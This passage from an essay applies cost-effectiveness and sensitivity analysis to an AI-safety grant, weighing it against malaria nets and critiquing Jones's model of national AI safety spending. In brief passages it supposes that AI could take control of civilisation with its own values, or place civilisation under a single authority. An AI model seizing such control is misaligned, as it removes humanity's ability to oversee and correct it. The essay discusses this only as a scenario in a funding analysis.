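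Future centuries could also be more valuable than this one, if more people live in them or live better. *High risk, low reward* includes a case in which the value of a century grows with the square of time. If the risk is 20% in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the present century, compared with 0.1 times if value stays constant. If the risk is 0.2% in every century, the same proportional cut is worth about 50,000 times the present century. The gain is much smaller at the higher risk because humanity is unlikely to survive to the later, more valuable centuries.

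### The time of perils

The conflict disappears if the risk is high now but will be very low later, a hypothesis known as the time of perils. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations that invent dangerous technology either destroy themselves or learn to control it and are safe from then on.

If the risk falls from *r* to *q* after this century, surviving the century is worth *v*/*q* instead of *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *k* therefore gains:

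*k* × *r* × *v*/*q*

If *r* = 10%, *q* = 0.01% and *k* = 1%, the gain is ten centuries. If the risk stayed at 10% forever, the gain would be a hundredth of a century, so one belief about the distant future changes the answer by a factor of a thousand. No observation made today could show what the extinction risk will be in 2300.

The perilous period also has to be short for reducing risk to be worth much. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% if the risk per century falls to 0.01% after the perilous period. The cut is worth 160 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, 27 if it lasts ten, and only a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to spend nearly everything on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year they should enjoy the time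 left, because they will almost certainly die anyway.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Ord, like Sagan, hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would reduce the risk a thousandfold. If all countries united, for example, a government that now represents 5% of humanity would be responsible for twenty times as many people. It might then value safety twenty times as much, which is far too small a change to reduce the risk a thousandfold.

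He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a rational society eventually spends enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while the danger from AI and engineered diseases comes mainly from technology. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. Countries may also spend too little on safety because most of the benefit goes to other countries.

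He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the perilous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks. For someone funding AI safety, this is probably the most important argument. The danger from AI might also be largely a one-off, since humanity may only need to get through the arrival of superhuman AI once, whereas nuclear weapons stay dangerous for as long as they exist. But the danger would continue if many competing AI systems kept inventing new weapons, and I don't see how anyone could rule that out.

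The time of perils hypothesis can affect a funder's decision even if the funder doesn't believe it. In the example with *k* = 1%, a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true is worth a tenth of a century, ten times the gain under constant risk. The weak version of the grant saves 100 lives if the risk stays at 20%, but 200,000 if it falls to 0.01% after this century. A 1% chance of that fall is just enough for the grant to match nets. To decline the weak grant for this reason, a funder would have to be more than 99% sure that the risk won't fall so far, and a 1% chance is too large to raise the usual worries about fanaticism, which concern negligible probabilities. But someone also has to defend the 1%, because at 0.01% the hypothesis adds only 20 lives.

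### More realistic paths

Constant risk and a single sudden drop are both crude assumptions. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends the model to 20 scenarios, combining four paths for risk with five paths for the value of each year. In some of them, humanity passes through several dangerous periods or the risk declines gradually. Muñoz Morán's technical report, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, gives the full calculations and also varies how long an action keeps the risk down.

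The results for an action that removes 0.01% of the risk for five years show how much depends on the scenario. The table converts them into time in a world like today's:

| Path of risk | Each year is worth the same | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 hours | 4 months |
| Time of perils | 3 days | 55,000 years |

Cubic growth is a common way to model humanity spreading through space. It multiplies the action's value by about 700 if risk is constant, but by about 6 million under the time of perils assumption. Cubic growth and the time of perils are both optimistic assumptions that reinforce each other, and adopting both determines a funder's answer before the funder examines the grant. Adding a second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth, so the result doesn't require all danger to end for good.

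How long the effect lasts also matters. In the time of perils, an action that lowers the risk for fifty years is worth about ten times as much as one that lowers it for five. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions have effects lasting longer than fifty years, because politics and technology change and somebody else might have done the same thing later. A safety technique for today's AI systems could easily be obsolete within three years.

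In all 20 scenarios the total value is finite, even if the universe lasts forever. This is useful because an infinite value in one scenario would outweigh all the others, however unlikely that scenario was. The proof requires that the risk never falls to zero and that value doesn't grow exponentially without limit.

Christian Tarsney raises another problem with counting the long future, which he calls the epistemic challenge. We might be able to affect whether humanity survives the next thousand years, but later events can wipe out the difference. If humanity dies out in the year 4000 anyway, saving it now gains at most two thousand years. The further ahead we look, the more likely it is that such an event will have occurred.

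Thorstad describes the model Tarsney uses to test this. A donor with $1 million can either buy 10,000 years of healthy life with certainty or slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. After that, humanity settles the stars in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star adds 5% of the value of Earth. Even with such rapid expansion, reducing extinction risk is the better choice only if the later risk is below about 1.34% per century.

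Thorstad thinks the settlers wouldn't move on so quickly. If each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before settlers leave for the next star, five light-years away, the threshold falls to about 0.145% per century. At 1.34%, the sure gain is then 500 times better. So a guess about how quickly space colonies fill up can reverse a decision about $1 million today. A funder who believes in the time of perils will still find the risk below both thresholds.

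### Whether the future is good

The analysis so far has assumed that a longer future is always better. If most future lives contain more suffering than happiness, preventing extinction could do harm, and a larger *V* would increase that harm. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the importance of reducing extinction risk depends largely on whether humanity's survival is good and, if so, how good.

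*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that the future should be good on average if our descendants are powerful enough to get what they want. They will probably value many of the things we value, or things we are indifferent to, and are unlikely to want exactly what we consider bad. The essay gives little weight to the further argument that our descendants can always decide later whether to expand into space, because the worst futures are probably those in which cruel or indifferent agents make that decision.

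*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* adds that the answer depends on how humanity dies out. An event that destroyed all life would also end the suffering of wild animals, while one that killed only humans would leave the animals without the only species that might someday help them. The answer also depends on whether another intelligent species would replace us.

Kruus argues that we may have no idea how good the distant future will be. Estimates of the future's value assume good lives for at least 100 million years, but political and economic forecasts do little better than chance after five or ten years, and population projections rarely extend much beyond a century. If good and bad futures are equally likely, the expected value of the distant future is zero, and *V* includes only the people alive now.

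He tests this on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity programme, for which they published six estimates. He reports that if good and bad futures are equally likely, the programme beats GiveWell's best charities on only one of the six. If the probability of a good future rises from 50% to 50.1%, it beats them on four.

These figures seem to leave out that the programme removes only 1% of the risk. In the most favourable case, the risk is 2% a century and extinction would cost 8 billion people 50 years of life each. Removing 1% of that risk saves 80 million years of life, so spending $250 billion works out at about $3,100 per year of life, rather than Kruus's $32. With the 1% included, the programme loses on all six estimates when good and bad futures are equally likely. For it to win on four, the probability of a good future on his model must be about 81%, rather than 50.1%. Kruus concludes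 that the case for biosecurity survives mild doubts about the future, but it seems much more fragile on the corrected numbers.

The AI grant in the running example is assumed to be far more cost-effective than nets, so it remains the better choice even if the future is only slightly more likely to be good than bad. In Kruus's model, with 10¹⁶ lives to come, the grant does as much good as saving about 5 million people if the chance of a good future is 50.1%, and as much harm as killing about 5 million if the chance is 49.9%. At exactly 50%, the distant future doesn't affect the decision, and the funder compares only the 4,000 living people the grant would save with the 2,000 that nets would save.

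Greaves and MacAskill have a reply specific to AI. If AI takes control, a civilisation may still last for millions of years, but with the AI's values. Safety work would then improve a long future that is coming anyway, which is worthwhile even for someone who thinks the future will be bad. Here *V* is the difference between two futures, so the population estimates above don't measure it. Kruus accepts the argument but suspects that improving the distant future is harder than improving the near one. The funder would also have to judge whether an AI's civilisation would be worse than ours, and by how much, which is at least as hard to check as any other number in the formula.

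## Varying the parameters singly and together

The funder now has a range for each number in the formula. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a result, or a choice based on it, changes when the inputs change. With the same ranges, a grant can look safe or fragile depending on whether the analyst varies the inputs one at a time, in pairs or all at once.

### One input at a time

The switching thresholds already show the effect of varying one input at a time. The grant stays ahead of nets until *p* falls to 0.5%, *f* to 0.25, *e* to 1 in 20,000 or *V* to 4 billion, so any one of them alone can lose almost half its value without changing the ranking.

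Analysts often draw this kind of test as a tornado diagram. Each input gets a horizontal strip, which runs from the result at the low end of its range to the result at the high end, while all the other inputs stay at their central values. The longest strip goes at the top and the shortest at the bottom, so the picture looks like a funnel. With the ranges from the earlier sections, the strips for the grant would be:

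| Input | Range | Benefit divided by bar |
|---|---|---|
| Value at stake, *V* | 8 billion to 10¹⁶ lives | 2 to 2.5 million |
| Baseline probability, *p* | 0.1% to 25% | 0.2 to 50 |
| Effect of the grant, *e* | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 1,500 | 0.08 to 13 |
| Bar, *B* | 900 to 2,900 lives | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Tractable fraction, *f* | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 3.6 |

The grant passes if the ratio is above 1. The strip for *V* is by far the longest, but it never drops below 2, so no value of *V* in that range would change the decision. The strip for *f* is the shortest, but it crosses 1. A funder should therefore draw a vertical line at 1 and check which strips cross it, since a strip's length mostly shows how uncertain the estimate is.

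*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) points out that a tornado diagram can't reveal a curved relationship, because it uses only two points per input. This doesn't matter here, because the benefit is proportional to *p*, *f*, *e* and *V*. It would matter if a nearly certain catastrophe were also nearly impossible to prevent. The grant would then achieve little when *p* is very low or very high and a lot in between, and a diagram that used only the two extremes would miss the larger benefit between them.

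The margin is much less comfortable when several inputs fall together. If *p*, *f* and *e* are each 21% lower (0.79%, 0.395 and about 1 in 12,700), the benefit falls to 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 49% of its original value, or about 1,970 lives, and nets become the better choice. Nobody could tell whether these values or the original ones are more accurate. If *V* falls as well, a 16% reduction in each of the four inputs is enough to make nets the better choice.

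Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, use geometry to explain the general problem with varying one input at a time. The possible values of three inputs form a cube, with the central estimate in the middle. Moving one input at a time from that estimate stays within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which fills only about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills 0.25% of the space. The corners, where several inputs are extreme at once, stay unexplored. In their review of 280 highly cited papers, 42% of the sensitivity analyses varied inputs one at a time. The method is popular partly because it is easy to interpret, since any change in the result must come from the one input that moved.

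### Two at a time

A two-way analysis varies a pair of inputs and records the result for every combination. This table gives the ratio of benefit to bar for different values of *p* and *e*, with *f* at 0.5, *V* at 8 billion and *B* at 2,000:

| *p* | *e* = 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 10 | 50 | 333 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 2 | 10 | 67 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.4 | 2 | 13 |
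| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The grant breaks even where *p* × *e* equals 1 in 2 million, along a diagonal just below the cells that contain a 2. Two people who disagree about both inputs can each find their cell and see whether the disagreement changes the decision. Someone who puts *p* at 25% and *e* at 1 in 50,000 has a very different view of AI from someone who puts them at 1% and 1 in 1,500, but both should fund the grant.

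The grant passes in ten of the sixteen cells. This share isn't a probability, because a different choice of rows and columns would change it. The table also doesn't show the effect of the other inputs. If *f* is 0.2 instead of 0.5, every ratio falls by 60%, and four of the ten passing cells fail. Covering every pair of five inputs would take ten tables, and none would show three inputs changing together.

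An analyst can vary several inputs at once by writing scenarios. A sceptic's scenario might put *p*, *f* and *e* at the bottom of their ranges, and the grant then saves about six lives. With all three at the top, it saves 1.2 million. Because the benefit rises with each input, every other combination within the ranges gives a result between these two. But if the inputs are unrelated, they are unlikely to all be at their worst, and a funder who required a grant to succeed even in that case would fund almost nothing in this field.

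### All at once

Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs together by giving each one a probability distribution. A computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the ratio of benefit to bar, and repeats this many thousands of times. The economist Charles Jones tested his model of AI risk this way, and the next section describes his results.

Suppose the funder keeps *V* at 8 billion and is 90% confident that each of the other inputs lies within its range, and that the distributions are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so that half the middle value is as likely as twice that value. The ratio then has a median of 1.7, and its base-10 logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.02. If we round these to 2 and 1, about two thirds of the draws give a ratio between 0.2 and 20.

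In 38% of the draws the ratio is below 1, so nets are better. Yet the mean ratio is about 28. (The median is 2, and for this kind of distribution the mean is the median multiplied by e^(2.65*s*²), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *s* is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm.)

The 38% is the probability that a funder who makes the grant would regret it after learning the true value of every input. A funder who wants to save the most lives on average should use the mean, which at 28 times the bar clearly favors making the grant. The median describes a typical draw, but it doesn't directly determine the probability of regret or the average number of lives saved.

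The chance that the grant saves nobody is separate from the 38%. It is close to 100% in nearly every draw, because the grant only slightly changes the probability of a rare event. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance. Nobody can know in advance how high a river will rise, but engineers can study how much water a levee will withstand. Each draw in the funder's simulation already averages over chance events, and the spread between draws comes from ignorance of the parameters.

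A probability of regret also leaves out the size of the regret. Felli and Hazen (1998) criticise measures of decision sensitivity on these grounds in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*. With the bar at 2,000 lives, the grant saves about 1,300 fewer lives on average in the draws where nets are better, and the shortfall can't exceed 2,000 unless the grant does harm. In the other draws, the grant saves about 89,000 more lives than nets.

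### Which input matters most

A simulation can also show where the uncertainty comes from. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the result among the inputs. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the funder learned its true value:

first-order index = Var(E[result | input]) / Var(result)

The total index also includes the variance that the input causes in combination with others. Those combined effects count towards every input involved, so the total indices can add up to more than 100%. For the grant, the indices are:

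| Input | First-order, logarithm of the ratio | First-order, ratio itself | Total, ratio itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 51% | 6% | 94% |
| *e* | 43% | 4% | 91% |
| *f* | 4% | 0.1% | 19% |
| *B* | 2% | 0.1% | 12% |

These columns come from the same simulation. On a logarithmic scale, the inputs add up, so each accounts for a separate share of the variance. On the ordinary scale they multiply, and a high *p* produces an enormous benefit only if *e* is high too, so learning *p* alone removes only 6% of the variance. A claim that one input "explains half the uncertainty" is therefore incomplete unless the scale is given.

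The input with the largest Sobol index still might not affect the choice. Straub and colleagues describe how Switzerland compared three possible sites for storing nuclear waste deep underground. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate of rock uplift has a large effect on this probability, so it has a large Sobol index at each site. But it affects all the sites in the same direction, and Nördlich Lägern has the lowest probability whatever the rate, so more research on uplift would improve the estimates without changing the choice.

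*p* accounts for half the variance in the logarithm of the grant's estimate. It cancels out when the funder compares the grant with another AI safety project that addresses the same risk, but it matters a great deal when the alternative is malaria nets.

Sobol indices also don't depend on how close the decision is. In another of Straub and colleagues' examples, a flood basin on the Danube costs €41.8 million and is expected to prevent €48.5 million of damage, with future benefits discounted by 2% a year. At 1%, the basin is so clearly worthwhile that learning any of the uncertain inputs would be very unlikely to change the decision, but the Sobol indices stay the same. They also stay the same if the AI funder counts 800 billion lives instead of 8 billion and keeps the same bar, although the share of draws in which nets win drops from 38% to 1%.

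Monte Carlo filtering, which Kozlova and Yeomans recommend for results with a threshold, is closer to what a funder needs. The analyst sorts the draws by whether they pass the threshold and compares the inputs in the two groups. For the grant, *p* is typically a little over 3% in the passing draws and about 0.5% in the failing ones. The typical values of *f* are 0.45 and 0.39, so arguing about *f* is unlikely to help much in deciding on the grant. The value of information, a measure covered later, also accounts for how much a changed decision would be worth.

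### How a robust result can be an artefact

All of these methods start from ranges that somebody chose. An analyst who wants the grant to pass could lower *p*, *f* and *e* by 20% each, which looks like a reasonable stress test, and report that it still saves 2,048 lives, even though it would have failed at 21%. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) quotes a definition of pseudo-science as work in which analysts have to suppress the uncertainty in their inputs to keep the result from becoming indeterminate. Uncertainty can also be exaggerated, as tobacco companies did with the effects of smoking, and a critic could make any grant look fragile by stretching *p* down to one in a billion. A range that stops just short of the switching threshold is suspicious, as is the same percentage applied to every input. It helps if the funder wrote down the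 ranges, and the reasons for them, before calculating the result.

Even honestly chosen ranges can mislead if the inputs are correlated. A very high *p* may go with a low *f*, the removable share of the risk, because the reasons for thinking that AI is extremely dangerous are often reasons for thinking that research won't help. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, *p* is 20% and *f* is 2%, while in the other *p* is 1% and *f* is 80%. Multiplying the average *p* (10.5%) by the average *f* (41%) gives about 4.3%, but the correct average of *p* × *f* is 0.6%. If *e* is 1 in 30,000, the first figure implies about 11,000 lives saved and the second 1,600, which fall on opposite sides of the bar.

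The same applies to *p* and *e*. If their logarithms have a correlation of −0.5 instead of zero, the mean ratio in the simulation falls from 28 to about 8. A correlation of +0.5, which might make sense if the risk is high mainly because few people have worked on it, raises the mean to about 104. The probability that nets are better changes much less, from 34% to 40%. The standard method for calculating Sobol indices also stops working when inputs are dependent. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) explains that the indices are easy to interpret for independent inputs because the variance can then be divided in only one way.

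Banks made a costly mistake of this kind before the 2008 financial crisis. They priced bundles of up to two thousand mortgages with a formula that needed the correlation between defaults, which they estimated from years when house prices were rising. Few people defaulted at the same time in those years, so the formula made mass default look very unlikely. A simple check for an AI grant is to take ten random draws of the parameters and try to describe the world each one represents. If *p* is 25% and *f* is 0.9, AI is extremely dangerous and yet almost all of the danger is removable, which could be true, but someone should be able to explain how.

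A comparison can also be unfair because it treats only one option as uncertain. In the Danube calculation, fourteen uncertain inputs affect the damage that the basin prevents, but its cost is fixed, even though construction projects often go over budget. The AI funder's simulation does vary the bar, but mostly between 900 and 2,900 lives, roughly a threefold range. In GiveWell's sensitivity analysis for its Congo grant, the middle half of the results alone had a nearly fourfold spread. Suppose the AI grant's benefit has a median of 4,000 lives and its base-10 logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. If nets save exactly 2,000 lives, the grant does 28 times as much good on average. If nets have a median of 2,000 lives and as much spread as GiveWell found, their mean is about 3,300 and the grant does only 17 times as much good. If nets had the same median but were as uncertain as the grant,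 the grant would do twice as much good.

An uncertain bar can also make the average ratio favor the worse option. Suppose an AI grant saves exactly 1,000 lives, while the alternative is equally likely to save 100 or 10,000. The ratios are 10 and 0.1, so the mean ratio is about 5 in the grant's favor, even though the alternative saves 5,050 lives on average. Readers should count the uncertain inputs on each side and check that the analyst compared the average number of lives saved by each option.

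Varying a model's inputs cannot reveal that its formula is wrong. Engineers assessing Yucca Mountain, a proposed American site for nuclear waste, used a model with 286 sub-models. It assumed that water moves down through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Then researchers found chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the repository, which suggested a speed of about three metres a year. According to the account that Saltelli and colleagues cite, the model had treated the rock as uniform when it was full of cracks.

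The running example leaves out harm, although a 30% chance of it is enough to rank the grant below nets. An analyst who varied *e* only between positive values would miss this. To look for missing terms, an analyst can imagine that the grant failed badly, write down why, and check whether any input in the formula covers that reason. The analyst can also estimate the same benefit with a different formula, such as one based on the cut in risk per doubling of the field, and check whether the decision changes.

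The mean may also depend on where the distribution ends. In the simulation, half of the mean ratio of 28 comes from the top 1% of draws. In those draws, $10 million lowers the probability of extinction by at least one basis point, which most people would find hard to believe of an ordinary grant. This is what happens if the funder discards every draw above a certain ratio:

| Highest ratio allowed | Mean ratio | Draws in which nets are better |
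|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 8 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 19 | 38% |
| No limit | 28 | 38% |

A wider distribution raises the mean too. If the funder keeps the median at 2 but doubles the standard deviation, the mean ratio rises from 28 to about 80,000, because widening a distribution on a logarithmic scale adds far more lives at the top than it removes at the bottom. It seems wrong that a funder who knows less should be so much more enthusiastic. Someone who doesn't believe the result should question whether the median ought to stay at 2.

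For some distributions, the mean grows without limit as the cutoff rises. If the chance of a ratio above *x* is 1/*x*, the mean is about 7 when the distribution is cut off at 1,000, about 14 at a million, and about 21 at a billion. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that a cost-benefit analysis of climate change can have this problem. Because data on how strongly the planet responds to greenhouse gases are limited, the probability of very bad outcomes may fall too slowly to offset their increasing severity. If welfare also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should be willing to give up almost everything to avoid the risk, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. Any less extreme answer depends on where the analyst cuts off the distribution. The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions.

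It doesn't strictly apply to the grant as long as the funder counts only people alive now, since no grant can save more than 8 billion of them. If the funder includes the whole future, that limit disappears, and the result may depend entirely on the largest value allowed for *V*. The funder can check for this by calculating the mean without the top 1% of draws. For this grant, that mean is about 15, so the funder should still make the grant.

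Robert Pindyck makes a more basic criticism of climate models. In "Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?" (2013), he argues that the equations linking high temperatures to economic damage have almost no basis in theory or data, and that we can learn very little about catastrophes from the models, even though they appear precise. A thorough sensitivity analysis of an invented equation doesn't fix this. Pindyck would rather economists made rough, openly subjective judgements about how likely a catastrophe is and what avoiding it would be worth. The grant formula is fairly close to that, but running it with 100,000 random draws and reporting a result of "38%" can easily make the same guesses look like measurements.

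### Auditing the exercise

Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, and his colleagues developed sensitivity auditing because varying a model's inputs leaves too much unexamined. An auditor also looks at who built the model, what they wanted from it and what they left out. The word "Latinorum" in the title of their 2012 paper comes from a novel in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a villager. Saltelli and his colleagues think experts sometimes use mathematics the same way.

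They propose seven rules:

1. Check whether someone is using the model as rhetoric.
2. Hunt for hidden assumptions.
3. Look for uncertainty that someone has played down or exaggerated.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before a critic does.
5. Make the model open enough for outsiders to reproduce its results.
6. Make sure that it addresses the right problem.
7. Vary all the assumptions together, and concentrate on the one result that matters for the decision.

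Dutch researchers applied the second rule to an official estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year in the Netherlands. They found 35 assumptions, some of which the original report didn't state. Workshop participants, including experts from the institute behind the estimate, ranked the assumptions by likely influence on the result and judged how well supported each one was. The most influential assumptions tended to have the weakest support. The top-ranked assumption was that power lines cause leukaemia at all. The worst problems were in numbers that the institute had taken from other fields, so varying the institute's own calculations would not have revealed them.

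The AI grant has the same weakness. Its most influential inputs are *p* and *e*, and the low end of *e* comes from a guess in a forum post. The corresponding assumption at the top of the list would be that more safety research makes AI safer. The bar, which has the best evidence, accounts for only 2% of the variance on the logarithmic scale.

Saltelli and colleagues want people outside the profession to take part in audits. For this grant, those people might include someone who runs malaria programmes and someone who thinks the risk from AI is negligible, since both have a reason to look for mistakes that the funder's staff would miss. A funder that approves grants in 12 days can't do this for every proposal, but many grants share the same *p*, *f* and *V*, so one audit of those parameters would serve all of those grants. People can also use audits to obstruct decisions. In 2006 the White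 House budget office proposed a bulletin on how agencies should assess risks, and some critics saw it as an attempt to slow regulators in the name of transparency.

An audit may also end with people rejecting the model. Researchers who examined an estimate of the cost of a large nuclear accident listed 30 calculation steps and assumptions. The people they consulted found the assumptions implausible or contentious and largely rejected the model as a guide to policy. If that happened to the AI estimate, the funder would still need another way to decide whether to spend its $10 million on the grant or on nets.

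## What published models show when their parameters are varied

Researchers have modelled several decisions similar to the funder's, including how much a country should spend on reducing AI risk, how fast philanthropists should spend their money, and whether AI safety does more good than other causes. The inputs are guesses like those behind the $10 million grant, and the researchers varied them to see whether the answers would change.

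### How much a country should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of its income the United States should give up each year to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the country gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so Jones suspects similar spending could be worthwhile. Like Shulman and Thornley, he leaves future generations out of his main results.

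In his model, spending lowers the risk like this:

remaining risk = (1 − *f*) × *p* + *f* × *p* × exp(−*a* × *s*)

The share of income spent each year is *s*. The baseline probability *p* is here the risk if nobody spends anything on reducing it, whereas in the running example *p* already allows for other people's safety work. As before, *f* is the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove. To set the effectiveness of spending, *a*, Jones asks what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent its entire GDP on safety for one year. His central guess is half. He also assumes that the danger arrives all at once after ten years, which makes *a* equal to 10 × 0.693, or 6.93.

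With *p* at 1%, *f* at 0.5 and a life valued at $10 million, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Since exp(−6.93 × 0.158) is about a third, this spending removes about two thirds of the removable risk and lowers total risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones then changes one input at a time. These are his published figures, although a mismatch of units, explained below, probably makes them much too high:

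| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| A fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Four fifths are removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
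| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share stays above 5% in every row. Making the spending either more or less effective lowers the best share, a pattern that a tornado diagram can hide. More effective spending lowers it because a country with very good safety research doesn't need to buy as much of it.

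### Why a third of the simulations recommend nothing

A country should spend nothing if even the first dollar isn't worth its cost. In Jones's simplified version, this happens when

fraction removed by a year's GDP × years until the danger × value of the removable risk < 1

The value of the removable risk is what people would pay to eliminate all of it, measured in years of income. This value is 0.6 at the baseline, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Without the simplification, the product is 4.2. Any one input can therefore fall to roughly a quarter of its baseline value before the best share reaches zero. The thresholds are 0.24% for *p*, 0.12 for *f* and about 0.15 for the fraction that a year's GDP removes. None of the tests in the table uses values that low.

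Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing every input at random from a range in which all values were equally likely. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 1, the fraction removed by spending a year's GDP from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the wait from 5 to 20 years. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs but zero in 33.1%.

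Because three of the ranges start at zero, *p* and *f* each have a 12% chance of falling below their thresholds, and the fraction removed by a year's GDP has a 15% chance. At least one of the three falls below its threshold in about a third of the draws. In some of these, a high value for another input keeps the best share above zero. In some other draws, the best share is zero because several inputs are moderately low. For example, it is zero if the risk is 0.5%, a quarter of that risk is removable, and a year's GDP would remove 40% of the removable part. Any one of these changes alone would leave the best share above 8%.

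The proportion of zeros also depends on the upper limits Jones chose for the ranges. When he raised the limit on the risk from 2% to 10%, the average share rose to 20.7% and only 12.8% of the runs came out at zero. The median researcher in the last two AI Impacts surveys put the risk at 5% or 10%, which is outside his main range. Nobody has data that favours one of these ranges or shows that all the values within it are equally likely.

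Averaging the best shares is also a problem because in each run the country chooses its spending as if it knew every input, while a real government has to choose one share without knowing them. If *f* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, with everything else at the baseline, the best share is zero in the first case and 23.2% in the second, an average of 11.6%. But a government that doesn't know which case applies should spend 15.8%, because the expected number of lives saved depends on the average *f*, which is 0.5. With all of Jones's ranges, the best single share in his model is about 10.6%, compared with his average of 8.1%.

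### A mismatch of units

The baseline result looks wrong when converted to dollars. Jones uses consumption of $56,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $88,000 and lowers their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point. Jones scales the value of a life down to $7.5 million because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives, and discounting reduces it to about $6.8 million. The reduction in risk is therefore worth about $23,000 to each person, roughly a quarter of what it costs. Even removing all of the removable risk would be worth only $34,000.

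This seems to be because Jones measures spending in ten-year periods and the value of a life in single years, which makes the benefit ten times too large. If both use the same unit, the first dollar at the baseline buys 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best share of GDP to spend is zero. The published share of 15.8% is then correct for a risk of 10% instead of 1%. With the risk at 1%, counting one future generation makes the best share about 5% instead of 29.5%.

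With the correction, spending nothing is optimal in roughly 85% of draws from Jones's ranges, and it is also the best single choice under uncertainty. The value of *p* above which spending is worthwhile rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%. A large national programme is still justified at the median AI researcher's estimate of *p*, but not at Jones's own 1%, unless safety spending works better than he assumes.

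Safety spending may well work better than Jones assumes, since a year's GDP, or about $31 trillion, is a very pessimistic price for removing half of the removable risk. In the running example, $100 billion removes half. If that figure replaces Jones's and *p* stays at 1%, the first dollar buys about $80 worth of safety for Americans, and the best total to spend is around $630 billion over the decade, or 0.2% of GDP a year. This is much less than Jones recommends but about twenty times what the US government invested in all non-defence AI research in 2025. How much the country should spend therefore depends heavily on how well the spending works, which nobody has measured.

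In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, but places the risk within "the next decade or two", where the earlier paper said "the next decade". Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school in January, still reports a simulation result of slightly more than 8% of GDP, with zero in about a third of the scenarios.

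### Other doubts about the national estimate

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari praises Jones for tackling an important problem with little data, but doubts the comparison with Covid-19. The pandemic killed identifiable people, and the costs of fighting it were well defined. With AI, the catastrophe is more speculative and it is less clear what a country would be buying. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends are more predictable and its disasters more concrete, yet the United States spends only 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on it.

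Lashkari also questions whether a country can choose its safety spending separately from its pace of AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development too. He puts AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so the country in Jones's baseline would spend sixteen times as much on making AI safe as on AI itself. It is hard to imagine what that much money would pay for. He also points out that information about the danger will arrive over time, while the country in Jones's model chooses its spending only once.

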